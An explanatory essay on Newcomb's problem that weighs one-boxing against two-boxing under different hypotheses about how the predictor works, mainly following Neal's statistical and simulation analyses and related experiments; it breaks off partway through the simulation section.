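# Bayesian beliefs about how a predictor works, and which choice they favour

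## What is the decision problem, and why does the predictor's method matter?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars (K), and the other is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 dollars (M) or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put M in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and has good reason to think that the predictor is usually right. In most versions, the agent doesn't know how the predictor makes its forecasts.

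William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem. It reached the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969. He wrote that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people divide about evenly over which choice it is. Five years later he reviewed the letters *Scientific American* had received about the problem, and Gardner, the magazine's columnist, printed his reactions in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 were for taking one box and 37 for taking both. The other 22 were from readers who recommended cheating or called the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose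 one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

The payoffs, in dollars, are these:

| | The predictor forecast one-boxing | The predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 (M) | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 1,001,000 (M + K) | 1,000 (K) |

Nozick added a rule against coin-tossing. If the predictor expects the agent to choose at random, it leaves the opaque box empty.

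### The two standard answers

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that has the highest expected payoff conditional on doing it. Write R for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that its forecast is right, and suppose that R is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the standard calculation. Someone who takes one box finds it full with probability R. Someone who takes both is sure of K and finds M as well only if the predictor was wrong, which has probability 1 − R. So the expected payoffs are

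one-boxing: R × M

two-boxing: K + (1 − R) × M

One-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT when 2R × M exceeds M + K, or equivalently when R exceeds 1/2 + K/(2M). With the usual prizes this threshold is 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. Even if M were only ten times K, the threshold would be 0.55. At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth 900,000 dollars and two-boxing 101,000. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at R = 0.6. Neal thinks he was mistaken about how people would behave. EDT also favours one-boxing at that reliability, with 600,000 dollars for one box and 401,000 for two.

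Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only what the act causes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) contrasts this with evidential decision theory (EDT) by what each maximises. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average payoff among cases in which the agent does a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average payoff if something outside the situation set the act to a and left everything upstream of it unchanged. The agent calculates both averages from its own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong.

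The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. Let q be the agent's probability that it is full. Under CDT, taking one box is worth q × M, and taking both is worth q × M + K. Taking both is therefore worth K more whatever q is. R does not appear in either formula, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

Nozick's letter in Gardner's column gives an example of why someone might ignore such a strong correlation. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One carried a gene that causes both a fatal disease in early middle age and a leaning towards scholarship; the other did not. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and this seems right, since no choice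 of career can change who the man's father was. Two-boxers likewise say that their choice cannot change what is in the box. One-boxers answer that people who take one box go home with more money on average. William Bamberger, an economist among Gardner's correspondents, replied that this compares the average winnings of two groups of people, when the chooser needs to compare two acts open to one person. The two theories disagree about which comparison should guide choice, and more arithmetic cannot settle that disagreement.

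One can also evaluate rules of choice before the situation arises, while the rule can still influence the forecast. The rule that does best by this test is called the ex ante optimal policy. The economist Robin Hanson described this approach in a comment on the computer scientist Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. He said that a person already standing at the boxes gains by opening both, but that just before the predictor collects its last data, it is better to be someone who will later open one. How much effort to put into becoming such a person depends on how likely one is to meet a predictor. John Q (2016) says in *Solving Newcomb’s problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* that if the chance were as high as one in ten, he should cultivate the one-boxing disposition now.

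The other approach is functional decision theory (FDT). Its followers choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever it is computed, including by the predictor. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Newcomb's Problem* gives the same principle for the wider family of logical decision theories and derives one-boxing from it.

### What the usual statement leaves open

The problem as described so far doesn't specify how the predictor works. In Gardner's column, Nozick lets readers imagine a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains or, if they prefer, God. The online essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes a superintelligence called Omega that has been right on all 100 observed occasions, but doesn't explain how Omega predicts. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, gives more detail, describing an evil genius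 who scanned the agent's brain several years ago, though a scan only provides data that somebody still has to turn into a forecast.

The omission matters because the EDT and CDT sums both depend on assumptions that hold for some prediction methods and fail for others. This is true even though the EDT sum needs only R and the CDT sum doesn't need R at all.

For EDT, R has to be the probability that the forecast is right about *you*, given everything you know about yourself. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that nothing you know while deliberating may change your probability that the forecast is correct, given your act. What you know about the predictor's method could change it. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, you might reason that you have some unusual trait that fewer than a tenth of people share, and that the predictor's success with everyone else tells you little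 about its success with you. Neal notes that this is harder to believe if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time. Whether the worry is justified depends on whether the predictor looked at your age and schooling or at your actual train of thought.

The CDT calculation used the same q for both acts, assuming that choosing cannot alter what is in the box. That assumption fails if the predictor somehow receives news of the choice from the future, or is a conjuror who slips the money in after the agent has chosen. And if the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, the agent may, for all it knows, be the simulated one, whose choice causes the forecast.

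Wolpert and Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, base their diagnosis on this gap. They claim that the arguments for the two answers assume incompatible relations between the agent's choice and the forecast, and that the problem statement does not specify which relation holds. Neal objects that one of the two readings makes the forecast and the choice probabilistically independent, which removes the predictor's skill, the feature that makes the problem interesting. He adds that the forecast can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally. This seems right as a defence of the textbook problem, which tells the agent that the predictor is skilled. But an agent whose only evidence is a run of successes has to infer both the skill and its source.

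### The candidate methods

*Formalizing Newcomb's* (cousin_it, 2009), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, gave an early list of five kinds of predictor. A temporal predictor gets its information from the future, and a simulator runs a copy of the agent. A terminating predictor is a device, such as a brain scanner, that returns a one-bit answer in limited time for any situation and leaves the agent sure that it is not a simulation. A singleton is one of a kind, so nobody can build a second and turn it against the first. A cheating predictor, which another contributor suggested, uses a conjuring trick or unknown powers to put the money in place after the choice.

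The philosopher Toby Ord added several more in the same thread. The predictor might have been lucky with everyone so far. It might have calculated in advance what a deterministic agent will do, as people might for an insect or a computer program. Or it might fill the box at random and destroy the world whenever the result fails to match the choice. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, any surviving observer would then see a perfect record.

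For the purposes of choice these reduce to a handful.

The least exotic method uses statistics about similar people. The predictor sorts people into categories, such as, to use Neal's example, those with a college education and high blood pressure. It then looks up how often people in each category have taken one box and forecasts accordingly. Neal argues that someone with enough money and lax enough ethics could build such a predictor today, though not a near-perfect one.

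Aaronson has in mind a predictor that simulates the agent. He argues that an agent can base its choice on any passing memory or feeling, so anything that reliably predicts the choice must reproduce the whole agent. One of his commenters, Wolfgang, doubted this because the predictor only has to get one choice right, and reproducing a small part of the brain may be enough for that.

Analysis of source code lies somewhere between these two. The predictor examines the agent's decision procedure and works out the result without running it, as a programmer can often see what a short program will print. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in the 2009 LessWrong thread that people may be predictable in a similar way. Rice's theorem, a general result in computer science, rules out predicting every possible computation by this method. It does not rule out predicting people, who tend to hold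 firm opinions about Newcomb's problem and so are not very hard to predict.

If the predictor had information from the future, the choice would be easy. Leslie (1991) observes that nobody would find it paradoxical to take one box if doing so were known to cause the earlier forecast. Nozick explicitly sets backward causation aside in his 1969 paper, and most of the literature has followed him, though some of Gardner's correspondents refused to. Newcomb had a puzzle for them. If the predictor writes down a whole number and pays M only if the number is prime, can today's choice make a number prime? Nozick thought a believer in backward causation could answer that the choice would affect which number the predictor wrote, not the arithmetical properties of that number. However, excluding backward causation only defines a problem for philosophers to discuss, and doesn't show that an agent facing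 an actual predictor should give the possibility no weight.

Many people would first suspect trickery. One of Aaronson's readers said that after watching a hundred correct forecasts he would at least think he was dealing with a good stage magician. A trickster who changes the contents of the box after the choice makes the payoff depend on the choice, but one who has only faked the record, by using stooges as the earlier players, may have no predictive skill.

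### Mackie's argument

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, concludes that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything that readers naturally take the problem to specify (quoted in Neal). In his view, therefore, no method of prediction would meet all those conditions.

It helps to have the specification written out. José Luis Bermúdez gave five conditions in 2018, which Coelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, reproduces. Translated into boxes, they are:

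1. Two-boxing pays more than one-boxing whichever forecast the predictor made.
2. The full opaque box on its own is worth more than K on its own.
3. The contents of the box do not depend causally on the choice.
4. The contents do depend on it probabilistically.
5. EDT and CDT give opposite advice, with EDT for one box and CDT for two.

Most of the candidates violate at least one of these conditions. Information from the future and a conjuror who acts after the choice both violate the third. A lucky guesser violates the fourth. Simulation violates the fifth if Neal is right that CDT also favours one-boxing when the agent might be the simulated one.

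Coelho agrees with Mackie and offers a general reason for expecting failure. To believe that the forecast will match your act, without first knowing your act, you need some mechanism that links the causes of both. If the mechanism settles your act regardless of your deliberation, you have no decision to make, but if it leaves the act open until you have deliberated, Coelho says you can no longer be confident of the match.

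The argument is weak in its second half. Deliberation has causes, and people's conclusions about Newcomb's problem probably vary with their training and temperament in ways that could be measured beforehand. Neal requires only that participants be free to reconsider in the ordinary sense, which need not involve indeterminism, and he describes statistical predictors of modest accuracy that he claims meet every condition. Mackie thought it idle to ask what the player should do if the player's earlier character determines the choice, but according to Neal he softened this view for cases where the determination is not rigid. So Mackie's verdict looks much stronger against near-perfect predictors than against moderately good ones.

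Even if Mackie was right on every point, the agent would still have to take one box or two, knowing that one of the conditions had failed but not which. A commenter, brianm, asked the LessWrong catalogue's author what to do if the method were unknown. The author said he would assume "a prior over possible Omegas", with most of the weight on time travel and simulation because he found the other methods hard to imagine working, and would therefore take one box. Brianm replied that he would take one box in any case, unless he was confident of bluffing the predictor, and that he did not think the exact implementation mattered.

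### Belief about the method

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to rival hypotheses before it sees some piece of evidence. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products to sum to one. The results are the posterior probabilities.

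Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses: the predictor is skilled and right 99% of the time, or it guesses and is right half the time. Such skill would be surprising, so the agent gives it a prior of 1%. The agent then sees ten correct forecasts in a row. The likelihood of this run is about 0.904 if the predictor is skilled (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times) and about 0.001 if it guesses. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.00904 and 0.00097, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a posterior for skill of about 90%. The run doesn't help the agent distinguish between skilled methods, since it is equally likely under a simulator and a code analyst that are both right 99% of the time.

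"The predictor is skilled" is therefore too coarse a hypothesis to choose by. A useful one has to settle three matters.

A hypothesis about how the predictor works must first specify how probable each forecast is given each choice, which takes two numbers. A high overall success rate does not determine them, a point Neal credits to Isaac Levi. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone, it is right 99% of the time. But the opaque box is always empty, so even a follower of EDT should take both. The hypothesis must also explain *why* the forecast is correlated with the choice, because a follower of CDT will treat a forecast that the choice causes differently from one that merely shares a cause with the choice.

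The next question is whether the predictor runs the agent's own reasoning. If it does, the agent has to ask whether it is the real agent or the copy, which is a matter of self-locating belief. A predictor can also track the agent's reasoning without running it, and followers of FDT and CDT disagree about how much this should count.

Finally, the hypothesis must specify what the agent can find out about the method or the forecast before choosing. Several of Gardner's correspondents said that their choice would depend on timing. They would take both boxes if the predictor made its forecast before they had heard of the problem, but would try to settle on taking one if it was still gathering data while they thought. Access to the method raises a harder difficulty, which led the LessWrong catalogue to dismiss the terminating kind of predictor as impossible. If anyone can build the scanner, the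 agent can build one too, read the forecast and do the opposite. A commenter, brianm, objected that this shows only that the scanner cannot be perfect, and that a scanner that fails in one case in a billion is as good as perfect for the problem. Another, orthonormal, imagined a predictor that declines to play with anyone who has such a plan.

The main candidates differ on all three matters:

| Method | How probable each forecast is, given the choice | Does the predictor run the agent's reasoning? | What the agent can learn before choosing |
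|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about similar people | The forecast goes with the choice only so far as the agent is typical of its group; accuracy is moderate | No | Perhaps which group it belongs to and how that group tends to choose |
| Simulation | The forecast almost always matches, if the copy is faithful | Yes | Nothing that would distinguish the real agent from a faithful copy |
| Analysis of source code | The forecast matches as often as the analysis is sound, which for a simple program may be always | No; it works out the result by other means | Perhaps its own code, and with enough computing power the forecast |
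| Information from the future | The forecast matches because the choice causes it | No | Possibly nothing beyond the record |
| Trickery after the choice | The contents match because the trickster sets them last | No | Signs of tampering, if it can inspect the boxes |
| Luck or a faked record | Each forecast is equally probable whichever choice the agent makes | No | Whether the successes continue under independent checks |

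## What should you choose if the predictor uses statistics about people like you?

Neal concludes that you should take both boxes if the predictor uses statistics about people like you, although he thinks the answer changes if the predictor simulates you.

### How the predictor makes its forecasts

In Neal's model, the predictor divides the population into non-overlapping categories. For each category, it knows w, the category's share of the population, and q, the fraction of its members who would take one box. It then chooses p, the probability that it will predict one-boxing for a member of that category. It always fills the opaque box for these members if p is 1 and never does if p is 0.

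The obvious rule would be to forecast whatever most of the category does. But this would usually make the predictor better at recognising one kind of chooser than the other. Neal wants the same accuracy R for both, so he lets the predictor randomise. Its p values must then satisfy two equations:

among people who take one box: R = Σ pqw / Σ qw

among people who take both: R = Σ (1 − p)(1 − q)w / Σ (1 − q)w

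The sign Σ means the sum of the terms for all the categories. In the equation for one-boxers, Σ qw is the fraction of the population who take one box, and Σ pqw is the fraction who take one box and get a correct forecast. The sums in the other equation are the corresponding fractions for two-boxers.

Neal's main example divides the population into a large category, with 80% of people, and a small one, with 20%. In the large category 5% of people take one box, and in the small category 55% do. One-boxers from the large category are therefore 4% of the population and those from the small category are 11%, so 15% of people take one box and 85% take both.

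If the predictor follows the majority in each category, it correctly predicts 11 of every 15 one-boxers (73.3%) and 76 of every 85 two-boxers (89.4%). To make these rates equal, it must also fill the box for some members of the large category. If it fills the box with probability p = 0.139 in the large category and p = 1 in the small one, it correctly predicts 77.0% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy these categories allow.

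EDT can favour one-boxing even if the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers. If the accuracy is R₁ for one-boxers and R₂ for two-boxers, the expected value of taking one box is R₁ × M, and that of taking both is K + (1 − R₂) × M. EDT therefore favours one-boxing whenever R₁ + R₂ exceeds 1 + K/M, which is 1.001 with the usual prizes.

Even two crude categories take the predictor far past that threshold. Narrower categories should make its predictions more accurate, but collecting enough data for each soon becomes hard. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million categories, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to count choices in each. Neal suggests fitting a statistical model in which attributes interact only in pairs, which needs 231 parameters for twenty attributes. The predictor can then sort people into a few categories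 by the model's estimate of how likely they are to take one box.

The predictor needs some dishonesty to find out q, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do with a million dollars at stake. Neal's predictor convinces a trial group that they face a real predictor with accuracy R, perhaps by bribing others to testify to its record, and watches what they do. If their choices allow forecasts of that accuracy, the predictor can start making real predictions. If not, it tries a lower R on a new group. Neal admits that this search could fail, because each new announcement might change people's behaviour so that the true accuracy stays below the announced one. He thinks this is unlikely, since most human habits differ between groups and there is no obvious reason why this choice should be an exception.

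### Does the accuracy apply to you?

R describes the predictor's success with people in general. It applies to you only if the situation meets Neal's requirement that, given your choice, nothing else you know should change your probability that the forecast is correct. This includes what you know about your background, the predictor's method and how your deliberation is going.

He finds a failure of this requirement in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019). Cassandra, a game-show oracle, is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, which is the only thing Cassandra asked her about. The student's classmates have just jeered at another contestant for taking one box. The student takes both, finds the opaque box empty and goes home with 1,000 dollars. Neal points out that the student, whom the story seems to mock, could have worked out in advance that the box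 would be empty. Taking the 1,000 dollars was therefore sensible under either theory.

The same happens whenever you know your category and its p. The box is full with probability p whichever act you choose, so your choice gives you no further evidence about it. In the two-category example, someone who knew they belonged to the large category would value taking one box at $139,000 and taking both at $140,000. In the small category, the figures would be $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. A follower of EDT would take both boxes in either case.

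Suppose you know the values of w, q and p but not which category you belong to. This would be strange if the categories depended on height or birthplace, but Neal thinks it plausible if they depend on brain volume or gene variants. Before you choose, you give yourself a 20% chance of being in the small category. If you take one box, that chance rises to 11/15, or 73%, because most one-boxers are in the small category. Your probability that the box is full is then 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.139, or about 0.77. If you take both, your chance of being in the small category falls to about 11% and your probability of a full box to 0.23. Both results match R = 0.77, so Neal's requirement holds. It also holds if you don't know w, q or p, because the answer is R for every possible set of values.

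In an intermediate case, you know your category and its share of the population, but not how its members tend to choose. This ignorance is plausible. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first thought that nearly everyone would take both boxes and that a predictor could be about 90% accurate just by predicting this every time.

In Neal's Bayesian treatment of this case, you start with a prior over the possible values of q in each category and rule out any combination that would make the stated accuracy impossible. You then update on your own choice. Taking one box makes high values of q in your category more probable, and taking both makes low values more probable. From these updated beliefs, you can work out what the predictor probably forecast for people in your category.

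The table's two probability columns show some of Neal's results for two categories and R = 0.7. The dollar columns apply the EDT formula to those probabilities.

| Your category and your prior | Forecast right, if you take one box | Forecast right, if you take both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the population, uniform prior | 0.700 | 0.700 | 700,000 | 301,000 |
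| 80% of the population, uniform prior | 0.717 | 0.717 | 717,000 | 284,000 |
| 20% of the population, uniform prior | 0.631 | 0.631 | 631,000 | 370,000 |
| 5% of the population, uniform prior | 0.620 | 0.620 | 620,000 | 381,000 |
| 20% of the population, lopsided prior | 0.769 | 0.287 | 769,000 | 714,000 |

When the categories are equally large and your prior treats them alike, knowing your category is useless and the requirement holds exactly. The requirement fails slightly for someone in a small category, because the predictor can predict badly for a few people and still reach its overall accuracy.

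It fails outright under the lopsided prior, where you begin by expecting about 28% of the large category and 40% of the small one to take one box. You are in the small category, so yours looks like the category whose boxes the predictor fills. If you take both boxes, you should think the forecast is probably wrong and the box is probably full.

Even so, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff under EDT in every row, because the two accuracies still add up to more than 1.001. Neal's requirement is stricter than necessary for the theories to conflict. EDT favours taking one box as long as your choice is still strong enough evidence of how people in your category behave. As you become surer of q, the sum of the two accuracies approaches 1, and EDT eventually favours taking both boxes.

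A similar problem arises when you know something about yourself that the predictor doesn't, such as that you have read Nozick's paper or developed a headache while deliberating. In one of Neal's examples, you belong to a fifth of the population with a trait that the predictor doesn't record. Your probability that the forecast is right falls to 0.562, whichever act you choose. Under EDT, one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, at 562,000 dollars against 439,000 for two-boxing.

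Neal regards private knowledge as the biggest threat to his requirement. Someone who has just thought of a clever new argument for taking both boxes may well doubt that the predictor could have foreseen it from statistics about other people. Neal suggests that the predictor keep its categories secret or make them narrow enough that odd traits are common within them. This should help, but his calculations deal with one private trait at a time, and he concedes that nobody could do the formal calculation for everything a real person knows.

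### The smoking lesion

Neal's argument for two-boxing starts from a medical case. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that smokers get lung cancer much more often than non-smokers, but only because a lesion tends to cause both the smoking and the cancer. Smoking itself does no harm. As far as Neal knows, everyone agrees that she should smoke. Under a simple version of EDT, though, she should abstain, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Philosophers usually count such medical cases in favour of CDT, according to *Egan and Agents*, a paper on EDT.

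Defenders of EDT often answer with the tickle defence. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle". Susan can notice the craving before she decides, so she can already infer that she probably has the lesion. Lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence that she has it, so EDT also allows her to smoke. Neal suspects that people reach this verdict by thinking about causes and that the tickle defence came afterwards. He also agrees with the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, that if Susan can feel the tickle, her case can't show which theory is right.

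Neal therefore changes the case so that everyone wants to smoke and knows the same facts about cancer. The lesion now works by inclining people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke. Cravings no longer distinguish smokers from non-smokers, and Susan learns which kind of person she is only by deciding. EDT now seems to require her to abstain, while CDT recommends smoking. Neal thinks she should smoke here too.

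Ahmed and the philosopher Ellery Eells both reject this version. Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation, for whom EDT and CDT agree, so the lesion can't work by affecting which decision rule people use. Neal replies that we can imagine a population in which everybody has heard of it. Eells argues that a common cause cannot affect which rule a rational agent uses. Neal answers that intelligent people can be mistaken about decision theory for decades, as the history of Newcomb's problem shows.

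These replies successfully defend the example, but they do less to settle what Susan should do in it. Neal relies on agreement about the original case, where an EDT follower can justify smoking by appealing to the craving. Once he removes the craving, an EDT follower can accept the original verdict and still abstain. Neal asks how they would explain away the intuition that favoured smoking in the original case, and the tickle defence is such an explanation. He may be right that most people favour smoking for some other reason, but he offers no evidence for this psychological claim.

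The tickle defence also has a limit, which Ahmed discusses using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two people does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays. Suppose a player, Alice, thinks that she and her partner deliberate in the same way. Knowing her inclinations as she deliberates won't tell her what she will finally decide, so her decision is still evidence about her partner's. The same reasoning applies to someone choosing between the boxes if people in their category tend to deliberate as they do. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed accepts this while dismissing a lesion that affects the decision rule.

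### The same forecast for everyone

To connect the smoking problem to Newcomb's problem, Neal introduces what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for the whole population. It fills everyone's box if most people would take one box and leaves everyone's empty if most would take both. You learn that the fraction who would take one box is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

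Let R be 0.8, and suppose that you think the two possibilities equally probable and regard yourself as typical. If you take one box, your probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If you take both boxes, the probability that the opaque box contains the million dollars becomes 0.2. The expected values under EDT are then $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both, the same as if the predictor had studied you personally.

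Yet nobody in this population can gain by taking one box. If the boxes are full, one-boxers get 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxers get 1,001,000. If the boxes are empty, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get 1,000. Two-boxers expect to end up with less money than one-boxers expect, but they always get 1,000 dollars more than the one-boxers in the same population. Neal concludes that you should take both boxes, and that the same reasoning applies when the predictor uses many categories.

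### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often reply to such arguments with their point about average winnings: if two-boxers are so clever, why aren't they rich? In a line that *Newcomb University* quotes, Ahmed writes that "so too will one-boxing enrich us, and two boxing will certainly not". The reply fails within the impersonal problem, as Neal says. In the ordinary problem with categories it looks much better, because one-boxers really do win more on average. The figures from the two-category example show where the difference comes from:

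| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Large category (box full 13.9% of the time) | 139,000 | 140,000 |
| Small category (box always full) | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Everyone together | 770,000 | 231,000 |

Two-boxers do better than one-boxers by K within each category but much worse overall, because 73% of one-boxers belong to the lucky small category, compared with 11% of two-boxers. The impersonal problem shows the same pattern if one pools many populations, half with a one-boxing majority and half without.

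Someone who doesn't know their category must decide which row to go by. A follower of EDT uses the bottom row, since their choice is evidence about which category they are in. A follower of CDT replies that the person is already in one category or the other, and choosing differently won't change which. The CDT reply seems stronger for this method of prediction, because the whole advantage in the bottom row comes from which people are in the small category, and taking one box doesn't put anyone there. Ahmed would not accept this, because he thinks a choice can be worth making for the sake of a good outcome it doesn't cause.

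If the predictor uses categories, becoming a one-boxer before it collects its data can affect its prediction about you only if the change moves you into another category or you are in the sample from which it estimates q. Otherwise, the best policy to choose in advance is to take both boxes.

FDT is harder to apply because its choice depends on how many people in your category share your decision procedure, which the model doesn't specify. If nobody behind the statistics shares it, its output doesn't affect the forecast, and a follower of FDT takes both boxes. If many people do, its output also helps determine q, and one-boxing may be better.

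### Pollock's gene test

The philosopher John Pollock tried to settle the matter by imagining that you could find out the common cause. In his story, the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one associated with one-boxing and the other with two-boxing. You can take a test that reveals your variant and therefore what is in the box. Pollock says it is uncontroversial that you would then take both boxes, whatever the result. If so, you should take both without the test, and it would be foolish to pay 500 dollars for it.

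Ahmed replies that you face different problems before and after the test. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box only until the test tells you what is there. An act can therefore be rational at one time and not at the other. Anyone who insists that this change matters only if it alters what your act causes is assuming that EDT is wrong. This defence is fair, because Pollock's inference relies on the claim that only the effects of an act can count in its favour, which is the point in dispute.

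Neal presses the objection by asking what an EDT follower would pay for. He thinks that if the lesion affects the decision rule, EDT leads a person to pay a small sum for a test and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. He adds that the opportunity to take the test must be rare and come after the forecast, since otherwise it would spoil the predictor's data.

Neal's charge holds only if paying for the test is evidence that you have the one-boxing gene. Suppose that the two gene variants are equally common, R is 0.8 and the test costs 500 dollars. If willingness to pay is no evidence about your gene, paying and then taking both boxes is worth 0.5 × M + K − 500, or 500,500 dollars. Taking one box without the test is worth 800,000 dollars, so a follower of EDT refuses the test. If people who pay have the one-boxing gene as often as people who take one box do, paying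 is worth 800,500 dollars, so the EDT follower buys the test. In the first case, critics of EDT could instead complain that its followers avoid useful information, even when it is free.

Neal suspects that one-boxers resist Pollock's story partly because a single gene is so implausible. He instead imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry. The predictor is 80% accurate in this town, perhaps using church lists, library loans or bowling scores. You have little idea which of these differences influence choices, or in which direction. Neal argues that if you knew all the causal links, taking both boxes would plainly be right, and that because this holds whatever the links are, it is still right when you don't know them. His example is more believable than the gene, but he draws the same inference as Pollock, so Ahmed can give the same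 answer.

### What people choose

Neal's explanation of why people still take one box comes from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. Their paper, *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), treats Newcomb's problem as a case of "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something without believing that they can. Their main evidence came from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move, but would have refused if they had known it, whichever move it was.

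At the end of a session of such games, Shafir and Tversky gave 40 participants a Newcomb problem for points. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. They told the participants that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted this one. They also said that, so far, 92% of those who took only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. The program did not exist. Twenty-six participants (65%) took only the uncertain box, and 14 took both.

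At the advertised accuracy, one-boxing was worth 230 points under EDT and two-boxing 62.5, so the majority chose as EDT followers would. Shafir and Tversky disagreed with the majority, arguing that there is no reason to take just one box if the predictor is only a good judge of character working from a database.

Neal denies that this was a true Newcomb problem. The advertised accuracy was 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, which he considers a minor fault. More seriously, the stakes were around a dollar, so participants may have cared about something other than the money and had little reason to question the claims about the program. They also had little time to think, since the session lasted about 40 minutes. The published details don't show whether they believed the accuracy applied to them personally.

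Ahmed raises a different doubt, that EDT would also favour taking both boxes if participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations, which they could notice themselves. Neal sees little sign that they thought this.

These objections make the experiment a poor guide to what people would do for a million dollars after long reflection. But it suggests that describing the method as statistical isn't enough to turn most people into two-boxers. It also provides a rough check on Neal's model. Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule based on the earlier games would have correctly identified 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. The rule would probably be less accurate for other people, because they chose it using the same 40 people they tested it on.

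Later experiments gave less consistent results. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online studies in which a game-show machine with a perfect record predicts whether people will refuse 1,000 dollars. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants refused the money, which is equivalent to one-boxing. In the second, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about contestants before the show and bases its predictions on it, and 66.3% of 92 participants took the money.

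The researchers made two other changes when they added the sentence, so it may not explain the reversal, though it would help Neal's case if it did. They recruited from a different website, and they asked comprehension questions that drew attention to what happens when the machine is wrong. They think the questions mattered more, since Shafir and Tversky had also described how their program worked and still found a majority for one box. Both studies also excluded more than two thirds of their recruits, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding, so their percentages may not hold generally.

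## What should you choose if the predictor simulates you?

Neal's advice changes when the predictor forecasts your choice by simulating you. He argues that you should then take one box, and that CDT supports this, because you might be the simulation.

### How the argument works

In his 2005 blog post, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He argues that a perfect simulation of you is another instance of you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. To illustrate how a choice can depend on a passing memory, he imagines you counting the letters in the name of a childhood summer camp, a counsellor's name and "candy bar". The total is 27, which is odd, so you take one box. The simulated you counts the same letters. You can't show that you are the real one by pinching yourself, because the simulated one does and feels the same.

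The statistician Radford Neal had thought of this much earlier. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006), he mentions a paper he wrote on it about twenty years before, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The philosopher David Lewis came close in 1979, when he wrote that the ideal way to predict his choice would be to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such a process without noticing that they might be the replica.

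The order of events shows why no backward causation is involved. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post by a mathematics student who reached the idea independently, describes two agents, A and B. The predictor scans A and runs a simulation, B. B sees what appear to be two boxes and makes a choice. The predictor then fills A's opaque box or leaves it empty, depending on what B did. A chooses only after this, too late to affect the forecast, which B's choice caused. If you are facing the boxes, you don't know whether you are A or B.

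### The calculation

Neal assumes that you want the real agent to get as much money as possible, whichever of the two you are. This table gives the real agent's winnings in dollars:

| | You are real, and the simulation takes one box | You are real, and the simulation takes both | You are the simulation, and the real agent takes one box | You are the simulation, and the real agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
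| You take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| You take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −1,000 | −1,000 | +1,000,000 | +1,000,000 |

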